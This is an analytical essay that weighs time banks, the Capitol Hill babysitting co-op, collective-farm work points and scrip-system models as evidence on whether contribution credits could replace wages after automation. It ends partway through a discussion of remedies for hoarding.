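# Time Banks, Loyalty Points and Game Currencies as Evidence on Replacing Wages After Automation

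## What do wages do, and what is a contribution credit?

A contribution credit is a unit that an issuer gives for work or conduct it recognises, and that the holder can exchange for goods or services. Members of a neighbourhood time bank earn one credit for each hour they spend helping someone. On China's collective farms, villagers earned work points, which the farm converted into grain and a little cash after the harvest. If machines did most of the work that employers now pay for, could people earn their living in such credits by looking after relatives, volunteering or doing civic work?

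Andrew Yang proposed something close to this when he sought the Democratic nomination for US president in 2020. His campaign web page *Modern Time Banking* (Yang 2020) described an app that would award points for volunteering at a shelter, coaching children's baseball, tutoring a local student or fixing a neighbour's appliance. Users could exchange the points for a neighbour's help, tickets to a ball game or a meeting with a civic leader, but not for groceries or rent. Korinek and Juelfs (2022) note in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* that many designs for a basic income after automation would require recipients to join public works programmes or earn "social credits". Whether credits could replace wages depends on what wages do, and they do several things at once.

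### The jobs a wage does

A wage is first of all a claim on goods. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work, and they put labour's share of US output at around 60 per cent for more than a century. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official figures in which the share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. The two papers disagree about the trend, but in both, more than half of national income reaches people through their jobs. Most households have little else to fall back on. Korinek and Juelfs cite survey data in which the median American family's net worth covers about two years of income and 47 per cent of families have no stake in the stock market.

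A wage is also a general claim, which workers can spend as they choose, and the law protects this. The International Labour Organisation's *C95 Protection of Wages Convention, 1949* (1949) requires employers to pay money wages in legal tender, bans payment in "promissory notes, vouchers or coupons", and forbids employers to limit how workers spend what they earn. Part of the wage can be paid in kind where that is customary, at a fair valuation. In the United States, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Wage Payments Under the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938* (1967), an employer may use tokens to count piecework during a pay period but must redeem them for cash at the end of it. The employer may also count board and lodging towards the wage, but only at what they cost to provide. The purpose is to protect basic pay from "profiteering or manipulation by the employer". An American employer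 therefore could not pay the minimum wage in contribution credits today, and the risk of such abuse is directly relevant to any plan to lift the ban.

Wages also draw people to tasks that others want done. A hospital short of night nurses can raise the night rate until enough of them apply. In a labour market, one payment both recruits the nurse and supports her, but Korinek and Juelfs use a simple model to show how the two functions can be separated. In the model, a planner maximises total wellbeing and counts everyone equally. The planner gives each person the same consumption, *c* = *Y*/*I*, where *Y* is total output and *I* is the number of people (one of each type). The planner assigns work only to people whose productivity exceeds a threshold. As machines produce more, the threshold rises and the least productive workers stop first, since society loses least when they stop working.

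In Korinek and Juelfs's model, a planner assigns the work, so nobody needs an incentive to do it. They acknowledge that they set incentives aside. A contribution credit restores the incentive by tying income to tasks again. This is worth the trouble only if some tasks remain that people value, that machines cannot do as well as people, and that too few people would do unpaid.

Wage work also gives people bargaining power, because employers and governments have to consider that workers can withhold their labour. Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes and unions to lose their force once employers can use AI instead, and expect governments funded by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to represent their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares such governments with oil states, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and asserts that most people there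 live in abject poverty. This is a poor description of the Gulf. According to Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, most Gulf states employed over 60 per cent of their national workforce in the public sector in 2001, in jobs that were typically secure and well paid. Citizens without economic leverage can evidently live well, but they do so at the payer's discretion, and Chan and colleagues treat that dependence as a risk in itself. Credits for care or civic work would restore some leverage only if stopping the work would harm the issuer.

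Finally, a job brings routine and standing. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who studied an Austrian village after its textile factory closed in the Great Depression, argued that employment supplies five things besides money: daily structure, social contact, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory by pooling results from 106 studies. Employed people scored higher than unemployed people on all five. The gap was widest for status, at 0.94 standard deviations, and narrowest for social contact, at 0.39. When the researchers used these five factors and financial situation together to predict mental health, financial situation carried the most weight.

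In their figures for other people without jobs, retired people reported far less activity and social contact than employed people, but their status was only 0.16 standard deviations lower. Homemakers, who do much of the care that a credit scheme might reward, did not differ significantly from employed people on any of the five. Few studies covered homemakers, and Paul and colleagues suspect that many of them had a job to go back to. Still, status seems to come from holding a role that other people respect, and paid employment is one of several such roles. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to do without wages, but it is unclear what a credit would add for a carer whose neighbours already respect the work.

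Chan and colleagues add two findings that support this. In American and Swedish studies, 85 to 89 per cent of lottery winners kept working after their win, so their jobs evidently gave them something besides money. Among older adults, the benefits of volunteering appear at about one hour a week. These results may not carry over to a world with little paid work, because both groups lived in societies where most working-age adults had jobs, and the volunteers were mostly past the age of needing one. If they do, they suggest that routine and social standing are the easiest parts of a wage to replace, and that people may not need credits to replace them.

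### What counts as a contribution credit

A contribution credit differs from cash because somebody has decided which acts earn it and where it can be spent, whereas a shopkeeper accepts a banknote without asking how the customer got it. A ration is a fixed quantity of something that a person is entitled to because of need or membership, without having to earn it. A basic income is a regular, unconditional payment of money to everyone. A loyalty rebate rewards buying, so the miles a passenger collects on a ticket are a delayed discount.

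By this standard, airline miles are not contribution credits, and neither are the shares that American food banks use to bid for donated groceries. Both are still good evidence, because the people who run them face the same problems of supply, pricing and trust. The broader term "points economy" covers any system that distributes goods or services through units that are not legal tender, whether people earn the units, buy them or receive them as a grant.

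### Five design choices

Whoever sets up a points economy has to decide who issues the credits, what people earn them for, what backs them, whether holders can transfer them, and whether they expire.

The issuer is the body that creates the credits and sets the rules for earning and spending them. A rule that creates new credits is a faucet, and a rule that removes them is a sink. Faucets and sinks together determine the credit supply, which is the total number of credits participants hold at a given time. Because the issuer sets the rules for earning credits, it also decides what counts as a contribution, and people disagree a good deal about that.

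Backing is whatever is used to redeem credits, that is, to exchange them for goods or services. It may be goods, labour or revenue. In time banks it can be weak. Cahn and Gray (2015), in *The Time Bank Solution*, explain that a member who receives an hour of help has no legally enforceable duty to return it, and that some time banks pay for community projects by running up a debt in credits that everyone knows they will never repay. Cahn founded the movement, so he is a sympathetic source. Such goodwill is adequate backing for a lift to the doctor, but a landlord would want firmer backing before accepting credits as rent.

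When people can transfer credits, what one person spends another earns, and how well the system works depends on velocity, which is how often people spend the average credit in a given period. Non-transferable credits disappear when their owners redeem them, so the issuer has to keep creating more. Expiry dates push people to spend sooner but make it hard to save. They also increase breakage, the share of issued credits that nobody redeems.

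| System | Issuer | What earns a credit | Backing | Transferable? | Expires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time bank | Members' association | An hour of help, whatever the skill | Other members' time | Yes, for help but not for money | Usually not |
| Airline miles | Airline | Flights and card spending | Seats and partners' goods | Within limits, often for a fee | Often |
| Game currency | Game publisher | Play or purchase | Items inside the game | In many games | Rarely |
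| Collective-farm work points | Farm or production team | Days or tasks of farm work | The harvest, after the state's share | No | Settled after the harvest |
| Food-bank shares | National food-bank network | Nothing; the network grants them by need | Donated food | Through trades in food | No |
| Yang's proposal | Government at first, then local administrators | Volunteering and neighbourly help | Neighbours' time, tickets, prizes | Yes | Not specified |

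Only two of these systems, food-bank shares and collective-farm work points, exist to provide people with food. Nobody has to work for food-bank shares, so work points are the only case in which people had to earn the credits they depended on for their living.

### How points economies go wrong

Inflation happens when the number of credits grows faster than the supply of goods they can buy, so each credit buys less. If an arcade doubles its ticket payouts without stocking more toys, it will soon have to charge twice as many tickets for each toy.

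Hoarding means holding far more credits than the holder expects to spend, which takes them out of circulation. If every family on a school-run rota saves its tokens for a busy month, nobody asks for a lift, so nobody can earn a token by giving one.

Issuer manipulation happens when the body that makes the rules changes them to its own advantage after people have earned their credits. The simplest form is devaluation, in which the issuer makes each existing credit buy less. For example, a café devalues its stamps when it starts requiring ten for a free coffee instead of eight while customers have half-filled cards.

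Participation decay is a fall in the share of members who earn or spend credits. Once a few households stop restocking a book-swap shelf, the others find fewer books worth taking and stop coming too.

In the extreme case, a credit system can have a monetary crash, in which participants hold so many credits that nobody will work for more. Inflation and hoarding also affect ordinary money, but workers can spend cash at another shop or change it into another currency. They can do neither with a credit that only one issuer honours.

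### What a replacement for wages must do

A credit that replaced wages would have to cover essentials such as rent, food and medicine every month, at predictable prices. It would have to keep its value, so that credit earned in June could still pay the heating bill in December. It would need to attract people to necessary work, including less pleasant jobs such as the night shift in a care home. It would also have to provide for people who cannot contribute, such as young children and the gravely ill. Wages alone don't meet this last requirement, so governments supplement them with pensions and benefits.

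The test leaves out social standing because people can find it elsewhere. It covers bargaining power by requiring that credits keep their value, since holders with nothing to withhold from the issuer must trust it not to devalue the credits.

These requirements conflict. Yamada (2026), in *Universal Basic Income with Time-Decaying Currency*, simulated a society in which everyone receives a basic income in a currency that loses value over time, while wages come in ordinary money. Each simulated person chooses between essential work, lighter work for less pay, and no work. The results depended most on the fraction of a household's necessities that the decaying currency could buy. When that fraction was low, nearly everyone kept doing essential work, but above a threshold essential work dropped abruptly. The size of the basic income made little difference in either case.

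The model probably exaggerates the danger. Yamada held wages fixed, so employers in the simulation could not raise pay to win people back. The model also left out pride, habit and social pressure, all of which keep people at work. Its currency was given away, whereas people would have to earn contribution credits, and they would have good reason to do so if the credits bought groceries. For people who are able to work, the credits can therefore both buy essentials and recruit labour. But people who are unable to work would need enough unearned credits to live on, and others may prefer to live on the same allowance unless somebody decides, case by case, who is really unable to contribute.

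## How do neighbourhood time banks work, and why do members stop trading?

Neighbourhood time banks have issued contribution credits on a small scale since the 1970s, and Andrew Yang took the name of his scheme from them. They are useful evidence of how much people will do for a credit that buys little besides other people's help.

Teruko Mizushima opened one of the earliest time banks, the Volunteer Labour Bank, in Osaka in 1973, and some later Japanese schemes let people save hours for care in their own old age. In the United States, the lawyer Edgar Cahn began experimenting around 1980 and later launched "time dollars" in Miami, at first to get help to older people. Cahn and Gray explain that the motive for a separate currency was to reward raising children, looking after old people and keeping a neighbourhood going, which markets pay little or nothing for.

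### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a retired man needs a lift to a hospital appointment. He posts a request in the time bank's software, or rings the coordinator, who posts it for him. Another member has listed driving among her skills. She may see the request, or the coordinator may know them both and suggest the match. She drives him there, waits and brings him home, which takes two hours. One of them records the exchange, and the software adds two credits to her account and takes two from his. She can spend her credits on help with her tax return from a third member, who may never meet the retired man.

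If he had no credits to begin with, his balance is now minus two. Most time banks allow this, and Collom (2012), in *Key Indicators of Time Bank Participation*, notes that some encourage it, because a member who owes hours has a reason to offer some. Debt also gets trading started, since if every member began at zero and nobody could go below it, nobody could buy the first hour. Each trade credits one member and debits another by the same amount, so members' balances add up to zero as long as they trade only with each other. The time bank can upset this balance by crediting members for community work from its own account and never repaying those hours.

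An hour of legal advice earns the same credit as an hour of dog-walking. Cahn and Gray value this equal-hour rule because it gives standing to people whom employers pay badly or not at all. But the rule also prevents members from charging more when their skills are scarce. If twenty members want a plumber and only one member can plumb, she cannot charge two credits an hour, so most of them wait unless the time bank can persuade her to do more.

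A time bank's coordinator handles much of the communication. *Sharing is Caring* (del Moral-Espín, 2017), a study of Italian and Spanish time banks, describes the "time-broker" of the British and American literature as a salaried employee who keeps the lists of offers and requests up to date, organises events, and looks for partners and funding. Researchers in that literature generally consider the post essential, and somebody usually has to fund the salary even though members trade without money.

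### How many people take part, and how much they do

The typical time bank is small. In 2015 Cahn and Gray reported about 500 registered American time banks with more than 37,000 members in total, ranging from 15 members to about 3,200. British time banks had about 32,000 members. Xu, Sellers and Borowiak (2021), in *Coordinating Time*, combined 2017 records from the two main American umbrella organisations and found just over 480 banks, of which 155 had ten members or fewer and only 122 had more than 100. Gawthorpe (2017), in *Which characteristics of communities boost time-banking?*, calculated an average of 49 members per bank from data for the end of 2014.

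National totals for hours are less trustworthy. Gawthorpe cites one umbrella organisation's website for a total of 1.5 million hours exchanged by about 15,000 people. The same website listed 1,000,535 hours for a single bank in Ward County. By comparison, members of the Miami time bank, once the largest in the country, earned a little over 150,000 credits in 1993. The Ward County figure makes up most of the national total and may well be a data-entry error.

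Collom analysed every transaction of the Portland West Time Dollar Exchange, which a social service agency in Portland, Maine, opened in early 2002 and closed in June 2006. Its members exchanged 6,712 hours in 2,316 transactions. In total, 319 members traded at least once, but an average of only 49 were active in each quarter. The median member exchanged four hours a quarter, counting both hours given and hours received. Almost half of all members traded with only one other member. The host agency had the busiest account. Nearly half of the hours were spent helping with events and programmes for the time bank or other organisations, and much of this was ordinary volunteering recorded as exchanges.

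Carnero, Martínez and Sánchez-Mangas (2024), in *Time Banking and Social Capital Creation*, did the same for three time banks in Barcelona, with 452 members and 2,478 exchanges over two to three years ending in October 2016. Among people who had been members for at least a year, the median member traded between six and eight hours a year, again counting both giving and receiving. They picked banks with at least two years of activity and 500 exchanges, which excluded the least active ones, so typical figures for time banks are probably lower.

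The table compares the recorded hours with a full-time job of about 1,800 hours a year, or 45 weeks of 40 hours. It also includes two banks for which Cahn and Gray give totals. At a hospital-run bank in Allentown, Pennsylvania, 500 members together earned 10,000 to 15,000 credits a year. At the Miami bank in 1994, 3,000 members together earned about 12,500 a month.

| Time bank | Recorded hours per member per year | Share of a full-time working year | Source |
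|---|---|---|---|
| Three banks in Barcelona, 2013–2016 | 6 to 8 (median, given and received) | 0.3 to 0.4% | Carnero and colleagues |
| Portland West, 2002–2006 | About 16 (median, given and received) | 0.9% | Collom |
| Hospital time bank, Allentown, decade to 2015 | 20 to 30 (mean, earned) | 1.1 to 1.7% | Cahn and Gray |
| Miami, 1994 | About 50 (mean, earned) | 2.8% | Cahn and Gray |

The rows are not strictly comparable. A few very active members can pull a mean upwards, and the Portland figure is a quarterly median multiplied by four, which overstates the yearly trading of anyone who left after a few months. If giving made up half of the total in Barcelona, the typical member there earned three or four credits a year, for about half a day's work. The busiest member in the three banks gave and received only 175 hours in a year, a tenth of a full-time job.

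Time bank credits buy little, so members have little reason to accumulate them. Time banks therefore provide no evidence that credits can organise work on anything like the scale of paid employment, although people might do far more for credits that bought food.

### Why members stop trading

In *Beyond Longevity*, Xu, Sellers and colleagues (2024) interviewed founders and coordinators of 23 American time banks and divided a bank's life into six stages. The first is planning, and the second is a launch in which the founder recruits members. If enough people join for regular trading, the bank enters a development stage, and it consolidates once the founder has handed over to new leaders. If nobody takes over, the bank is "orphaned", which means the software still works and members can still trade, but nobody recruits newcomers or arranges matches. When trading stops, the bank is defunct. A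 bank can skip stages and can fail at any of them.

By the time of the interviews, five of the six banks with fewer than 20 members were defunct and the sixth was an orphan, while all four with more than 1,000 members were still running. Small size could be a result of failure as well as a cause, since a bank that folds in its first year has no time to grow. The coordinators and other researchers offer several explanations for declining participation, some better supported than others.

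**Members find too little worth buying.** Gawthorpe cites a survey in which members most often wished for a better variety of services. Collom sorted the services at Portland West into thirteen categories and found that 53 per cent of members traded in only one. A bank with 49 members will probably not have a plasterer available on the day someone needs one. The problem is worst at the start, when up to 90 per cent of a new bank's exchanges can go towards running the bank itself, as Xu and colleagues found. However, the Toledo Time Exchange in Ohio lasted only a few months even though it had more than enough people offering useful skills.

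**Reluctance to ask for help.** Toledo's trouble was on the other side. Two faith communities had set up the exchange together, and their members were happy to give but felt it was wrong to accept something they could have paid for. A Catholic charity's time bank in Louisiana failed in the same way, because members thought it selfish to expect anything in return and left their credits unspent. (Parents in a well-known Washington babysitting co-op also brought trade almost to a halt by saving their coupons, though for more practical reasons.)

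The balances at Portland West when it closed fit this explanation fairly well. About 45 per cent of members had more than two hours in credit, and only 13 per cent owed more than two. The larger debtors tended to be organisations, so many individuals had given time to institutions and never claimed it back. Two longer-lived banks had slightly more borrowers. Gawthorpe cites figures from a larger study by Collom, in which about 18 per cent of members at Hour Exchange Portland and 17 per cent at Community Exchange in Allentown had held some debt.

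Many members are willing to ask for help. In Barcelona about 20 per cent of members only received help, about 20 per cent only gave it, and the rest did both. The founder of a short-lived time bank in Indiana complained that people wanted "to be served and not to serve". Reluctance to ask seems to be strongest where members come from a tradition of charity, and some people get over it. The coordinator of the Onion River Exchange in Vermont at first avoided going into debt, but later saw a negative balance as a sign that neighbours had been kind.

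**Skilled members may leave because all hours earn equal credit, but the evidence is thin.** An economist would expect them to leave, since a lawyer gives up more than most members do for the same credit. Gawthorpe cites earlier research in which equal credit deterred people from offering the skills in most demand, and computer help was among the services that Portland West members traded least. But neither Collom's analysis nor the Barcelona study covered members' occupations, so neither shows whether skilled members left sooner than others.

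In Gawthorpe's own data on American counties, members exchanged more hours per bank where more families earned over $200,000, and fewer where more people were poor. If the equal-hour rule were driving off the well paid, one would expect the opposite. I would not put much weight on this, because county averages don't show who traded, and the suspect Ward County total could have produced much of the pattern if it stayed in the analysis.

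Lack of time is a more convincing reason for busy professionals to drop out, and it applies to badly paid workers as well. Members of Hour Exchange Portland most often said that being too busy limited their participation, and at Community Exchange people with jobs exchanged fewer hours. In a society with less paid work, one of the main obstacles to time banking would therefore presumably shrink. Gawthorpe did find more trading in counties with higher unemployment, by roughly 700 to 1,050 hours per bank for each extra percentage point, although the same doubts apply. Still, free time only removes an obstacle, and any retired members of Toledo's congregations would already have had plenty of it.

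The best-supported explanation for why members stop trading is that the time bank loses its coordinator or its grant. After the founder of a time bank in Media, Pennsylvania, left, the search for new leaders lasted about a year. Meanwhile, offers and requests expired, and members forgot about the bank. Without a coordinator, members who already know each other can keep trading, as one did by conducting another's wedding, but newcomers don't know whom to ask. Coordinators often leave because they are exhausted. One in California had a full-time job and spent both weekend days on the time bank. Only about a quarter of the banks that Xu and colleagues studied had a paid leader.

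Paying the coordinator prevents some of this exhaustion but makes the bank depend on a funder. *In a complementary currency ecosystem* lists 290 time banks in Spain, 223 of which depend on the local authority. Portland West closed partly because its host agency ran out of grant money, but its active membership had also been falling since it peaked at 117 a year before the closure. Collom found the same rise and fall at other American banks.

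The interviews are also biased, because Xu and colleagues spoke only to founders and coordinators, who are likely to notice how much depends on them. Members who drifted away might give different reasons. But the Media case is hard to explain any other way. Its software handled the listings and bookkeeping throughout, and the bank still failed because nobody was recruiting people and introducing them to each other. The founder of the Kola Nut time bank in Chicago expects any platform to "wither away very quickly" if its organisers leave it alone.

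### Does a short life mean failure?

Xu and colleagues argue that a time bank can achieve its purpose and then end. They point out that economists treat the opening and closing of private firms as a normal part of competition, yet when a time bank closes after five years, critics take it as proof that the idea does not work. Former members in Media went on to run a free shop and a mutual aid group. After the Cowry Collective in St Louis closed, its founder visited a friend and found that she had put up a sign-up list for her neighbours to swap favours. The founder of a time bank in Philadelphia that also closed said that "you can change people's lives in a year". In their earlier paper, Xu and colleagues quote a coordinator in southern Oregon who admits that few members take part, but recalls members helping someone who could neither work nor pay for help after an accident.

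Recorded hours also miss much of what members do. Cahn and Gray cite survey data in which at least half of time bank members do not regularly record their activity. According to Collom, some members forget, some already have so many credits that they do not bother, and others have become friends with the people they help and feel that logging a favour would be out of place. Some of the apparent decline in trading therefore comes from members helping each other as friends, which is what the founders hoped for.

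This is a good reply on the movement's own terms, because time banks aim to get neighbours to know and help each other, and they have met that aim if members no longer need the currency. It is much less reassuring for anyone who wants credits to replace wages, since an unrecorded hour adds nothing to a member's income. Even if Barcelona's members recorded only one hour in ten, the median would rise to just 60 to 80 hours a year, or about 4 per cent of a full-time job. Friends who stop counting are also helping each other without any payment. Credits helped introduce them but were not the reason they continued, and some psychologists suspect that rewards can even weaken people's willingness to help.

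### Are members better off?

Most of the evidence on wellbeing comes from asking members. In 2009 the Visiting Nurse Service of New York surveyed older adults who belonged to its time bank. Cahn and Gray report that 90 per cent said they had made new friends through it, 70 per cent were in touch with those friends at least weekly, and two-thirds said their access to health services and other resources had improved. Most also felt membership helped them stay in their own homes as they aged. Cahn and Gray mention no comparison group and no measurements from before people joined. People who make friends in a club are also more likely to still be members when it is surveyed.

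Cahn and Gray's other examples are no stronger. They say the hospital time bank in Allentown helped to reduce readmissions, but give no figures. In Madison, Wisconsin, a time bank ran a youth court for teenagers who had committed minor offences, and the number of police tickets at one high school fell from 126 to 26 between 2009 and 2010. But the police were sending offenders to the youth court instead of giving them tickets, so tickets would have fallen even if the teenagers had behaved as before.

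Transaction records allow a more objective test of the claim that time banks create ties between people. At Portland West, only a quarter of members ever both gave help to and received help from the same person. In the Barcelona banks the share was higher, between 33 and 46 per cent, and members averaged four to six trading partners. Carnero and colleagues also looked at whether generations mixed in the one bank with nearly complete data on age. Members over 65 there had 35 per cent of their trading ties with their own age group, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random matching, and only 15 per cent with members aged 40 or under. By contrast, an earlier American study by Collom found that older members traded more with people unlike themselves. Neither study of trading partners measured whether anybody felt less lonely or stayed healthier as a result.

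## Why do people hoard credits, and how many should be issued?

Unlike many time bank members, the parents in the Washington babysitting co-op were happy to ask for help, and they saved coupons to make sure they would have enough when they needed a sitter. Economists still use the co-op's story to explain what happens when a group has too few credits, and then too many.

### The Capitol Hill co-op

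In the 1970s, the 150 or so couples in the Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op looked after one another's children. Parents who went out paid the sitters in coupons worth half an hour each, so over time every couple would do as much babysitting as it received. Two members later described what happened in an economics journal article, *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis* (Sweeney and Sweeney, 1977).

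The co-op collected its dues in coupons, and the number in circulation fell. A couple with only a few left wanted a reserve in case several invitations came at once, so they stayed home and offered to babysit. But they could earn coupons only when another couple went out. As more couples saved, sitting jobs became scarcer, and couples grew more reluctant to spend the coupons they had. Saving was sensible for each couple, but the couples as a group could not save more because trying to save did not add to the total number of coupons.

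The co-op first required couples to go out regularly, but this did not work. It then issued more coupons. Couples with a comfortable reserve went out again, and sitting jobs became easy to find. But the number of coupons per member kept rising because of the co-op's budget deficits, according to an extract from the Sweeneys' article in kitchen table math's *boom and bust* (2011). The co-op's constitution fixed the price of babysitting, so it could not rise in response to the glut. Couples with plenty of coupons stopped sitting, and parents who wanted an evening out could not find sitters. Most members thought others were shirking.

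The economist Paul Krugman made the co-op famous in an essay for Slate during the Asian financial crisis. He argued that a slump can happen even when people have done nothing to deserve it. The co-op's members were good babysitters who were short of coupons, and printing more got them trading again. Krugman then imagined a co-op that lent coupons at interest. Its managers could lower the interest rate when too few couples were going out and raise it when sitters were scarce. But if everyone preferred to stay at home in winter and save coupons for summer evenings, couples might not go out in January even if the rate were zero. Economists call this a liquidity trap, and Krugman thought Japan was in one.

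Marginal Revolution's *The baby sitting co-op story, examined in light of the original source* (2011) attributes the shortage to the co-op's own dues policy. It also reports that the experts' remedy ended in a second crisis, which Krugman mentions in only one sentence. An issuer therefore needs to know when to stop issuing credits as well as when to issue more.

### A model of the right supply

Kash, Friedman and Halpern built a mathematical model of such a group in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (2012). Their companion paper, *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2012), calculates how many credits the group should have. They had file-sharing networks in mind, but the model fits babysitters just as well.

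In each round, a randomly chosen member wants a service, and each of the other members has some probability of being able to provide it. Those who can provide it decide whether to volunteer, and one volunteer is chosen at random. The member who asked pays the volunteer one credit and gains a benefit, γ. The volunteer loses α by doing the work. Because α is smaller than γ, every trade leaves the group better off by γ − α. If the member who asked has no credit, or nobody volunteers, the request lapses. Credits can't be spent outside the group, and members value a benefit less the longer they have to wait for it.

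The best plan for a member turns out to be simple: volunteer when holding fewer than *k* credits, and otherwise rest. She wants some reserve, because she may need help several times before she next earns anything. But each extra credit is useful only once she has spent all the others. Kash and colleagues show that she should work for another credit as long as

α ≤ γ × (the expected discount for the wait until she would run out).

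The time a member takes to run out of credits grows quickly with the size of her reserve. Suppose she gets chances to earn and to spend equally often, and that one period is the time in which an average member makes one request. If she stops working whenever she has five credits, she takes 15 periods on average to go from five to none. If she stops at ten, she takes 55 periods to go from ten to none, and few people would give up an evening now for a benefit that far away.

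If the group is large and its members are patient, everyone can follow such a threshold rule and nobody can gain more than a trivial amount by doing something else. There is always a second stable outcome, in which nobody works because nobody expects anyone to accept the credits.

#### An example with a threshold of five

Suppose that all members are alike and work only when they hold fewer than five credits. Balances then settle into what mathematicians call a truncated geometric distribution. The share of members holding *i* credits is

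λ^i / (1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + λ⁴ + λ⁵), for *i* from 0 to 5,

where λ takes whatever value makes the average balance equal to the number of credits per member. This is the general formula of Kash and colleagues for the case of a single type of member. When there are 2.5 credits a head, λ is exactly 1 and each balance from zero to five is equally common. At one credit a head λ is about 0.53, so small balances are the most common, and at four it is about 1.88.

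| Credits per member | Hold none and cannot buy | Hold five and refuse work | Requests that members can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 2% | 52% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 75% |
| 2.5 | 17% | 17% | 83% |
| 3 | 10% | 25% | 90% |
| 4 | 2% | 48% | 98% |

Balances settled quickly when Kash and colleagues simulated 1,000 members with a threshold of five credits and an average of two. The simulation began with an extreme split, with every member holding either zero or five credits, but after about three requests per member, the balances almost exactly matched the formula.

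The group does best when nearly half its members refuse to work. Refusals hardly matter in a large group, because one willing sitter is enough, whereas a member without credits always goes without. Even if each member can meet only one request in a hundred, 1,000 willing members will meet 99.99 per cent of requests. But the average American time bank has 49 members, and at four credits a head about 25 of them would be willing to work. If each could meet one request in a hundred, together they could meet only about 22 per cent of requests. A small group with varied needs should therefore issue fewer credits than the table suggests, and even then it will turn down many requests.

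#### Why the system crashes

The table keeps the threshold at five throughout, but real members would lower it as credits became plentiful. More of the people asking for help can then pay, and fewer members compete for the work, so anyone who runs short can expect to earn again soon. Because a reserve lasts longer, the benefit of one more credit comes later, and the member stops working at a lower balance. When others do the same, competition for work falls again, giving her a reason to lower her threshold further.

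Issuing more credits makes the group better off up to a point, because members who save less leave more credits for others to spend. Welfare per request is roughly γ − α multiplied by the share of members who hold at least one credit, and that share rises with the supply. Above a critical supply, however, thresholds keep falling until they reach zero. In this monetary crash, nobody will work for a credit, so credits buy nothing and welfare drops to zero. In one example Kash and colleagues calculated, with 10,000 members and a disutility of working equal to 8 per cent of the benefit, the crash came between 10.25 and 10.5 credits per member, and welfare was close to its maximum just below that.

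The best supply of credits is therefore only slightly below the level that produces the worst result. Kash and colleagues advise issuers to stay somewhat below this critical point, because a small mistake about what members are like could push the group past it.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Hens, Schenk-Hoppé and Vogt (2003), in *On the Micro-foundations of Money*, had 36 Zurich students play a trading game for real money, in six markets of six people. In each round a student could sell a unit of an unnamed good for a coupon or buy a unit with a coupon. Each unit bought earned the student either a high or a low cash payoff, depending on the student and the round. After about four hours of practice and play, all 36 had written down strategies with a threshold. When high and low payoffs were equally likely, the median student wanted to hold about four coupons, as the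 theory predicted.

Hens and colleagues then simulated these strategies on a computer with different numbers of coupons. Trade peaked at two coupons per person in four of the markets and at three in the other two. By five per person it had stopped in four markets, and at eight or more it broke down in all of them. Trade declined over several steps rather than all at once, partly because the students' thresholds differed widely, from 1 to 17. Selling also took the students no effort, so the game was a better test of the threshold rule than of the crash. Still, the results support the main claim that a group can have too many coupons as well as too few.

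### Hoarders, altruists, fake identities and loans

Some people accumulate credits out of prudence, but others simply like to have a lot of them. Volunteers who lent their computers to SETI@home, a project that searched radio signals for signs of alien life, earned only a place in a ranking, and some sent in fake results to climb it. Kash and colleagues model hoarders as members who always volunteer, however many credits they already have. When the supply of credits is fixed, hoarders make everyone else worse off because they take work from people who would have spent the credits they earned. The issuer can make up for this by issuing more.

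Hoarders also protect the group from a crash, since somebody is always willing to work for a credit. In one market of the Zurich game, a student wanted to hold 12 coupons, and trade continued at five and six coupons per person, when most other markets had stopped. The protection lasts only as long as the hoarders want to keep their credits. If they all decided to spend at once, the issuer would face the glut that hoarding had prevented.

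Altruists have the opposite effect. They help whether or not the other person can pay, which is like adding credits to the system. A few altruists make everyone better off, but if there are too many, the others can rely on free help and stop working. Kash and colleagues give an example in which each member can meet one request in a hundred, and the burden of doing a job is a tenth of the benefit of having it done. About 1,150 altruists are enough to make it pointless for anyone else to volunteer, however large the group is. After such a crash, the group still functions, but the altruists do all the work. On Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, 1 per cent of the computers supplied nearly half of the responses.

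Altruists in the model never tire, but the time bank coordinators who gave up their weekends eventually did. An issuer that relies on generous members should therefore keep the credit supply low enough that other members have a reason to work.

Fake identities are mainly a danger in online schemes. A member with three accounts can collect the joining bonus three times and has three chances of being picked for each job. The first few extra accounts help her most, so even a modest cost of opening one discourages many people. But cheating spreads, because honest members find less work and become more tempted to do the same. It can also crash the system. In the example with 10,000 members, 9.5 credits a head was an almost ideal supply, but it led to a crash when a fifth of the members each added one fake account.

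Borrowing helps for the same reason that extra credits do. Kash and colleagues studied groups of friends who pool their credits. A member can get help when her own balance is zero, and the pool needs a smaller reserve than its members would need separately. Its members work less often, so outsiders can earn credits more easily. Formal loans would spread these benefits to everyone, provided borrowers cannot escape their debts by rejoining under a new name.

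In a time bank, where members' balances add up to zero, the debt limit serves as the credit supply. If everyone starts at zero and may owe up to four hours, members have the same spending power as in a group where each starts with four credits and nobody can borrow. A time bank that never enforces its debts is in effect issuing unlimited credits, and self-interested members would stop working to earn them. Time banks presumably survive this because many of their members enjoy helping or dislike being in debt.

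### Which remedies for hoarding work?

An airline may profit when customers leave their miles unredeemed, but a mutual-aid scheme needs its credits to circulate, and its issuer can encourage this in several ways. Kash and colleagues analyse changes in supply in detail and recommend loans. They do not analyse expiry, holding charges or balance caps, although their condition for when people choose to work suggests what each would do.

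**Expiry** gives members a reason to spend but less reason to earn. If credits lapse after a year, nobody will work now for a credit she expects to need in eighteen months. Unless the issuer replaces lapsed credits, the group will also run short, much as the Capitol Hill couples did when the co-op collected its dues. Expiry is more useful in a glut, when the issuer wants to remove credits, though it still makes members less willing to work.

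**A holding charge** takes a small percentage of each balance every month. At 1 per cent a month, a credit kept for two years loses about a fifth of its value. Members have no deadline for spending their credits, and the issuer can share out the proceeds equally to keep the total supply constant. A charge might also help with Krugman's winter slump, since a coupon saved in January would buy less babysitting in July. But it lowers the threshold as expiry does, and it takes most from people who have worked and saved.

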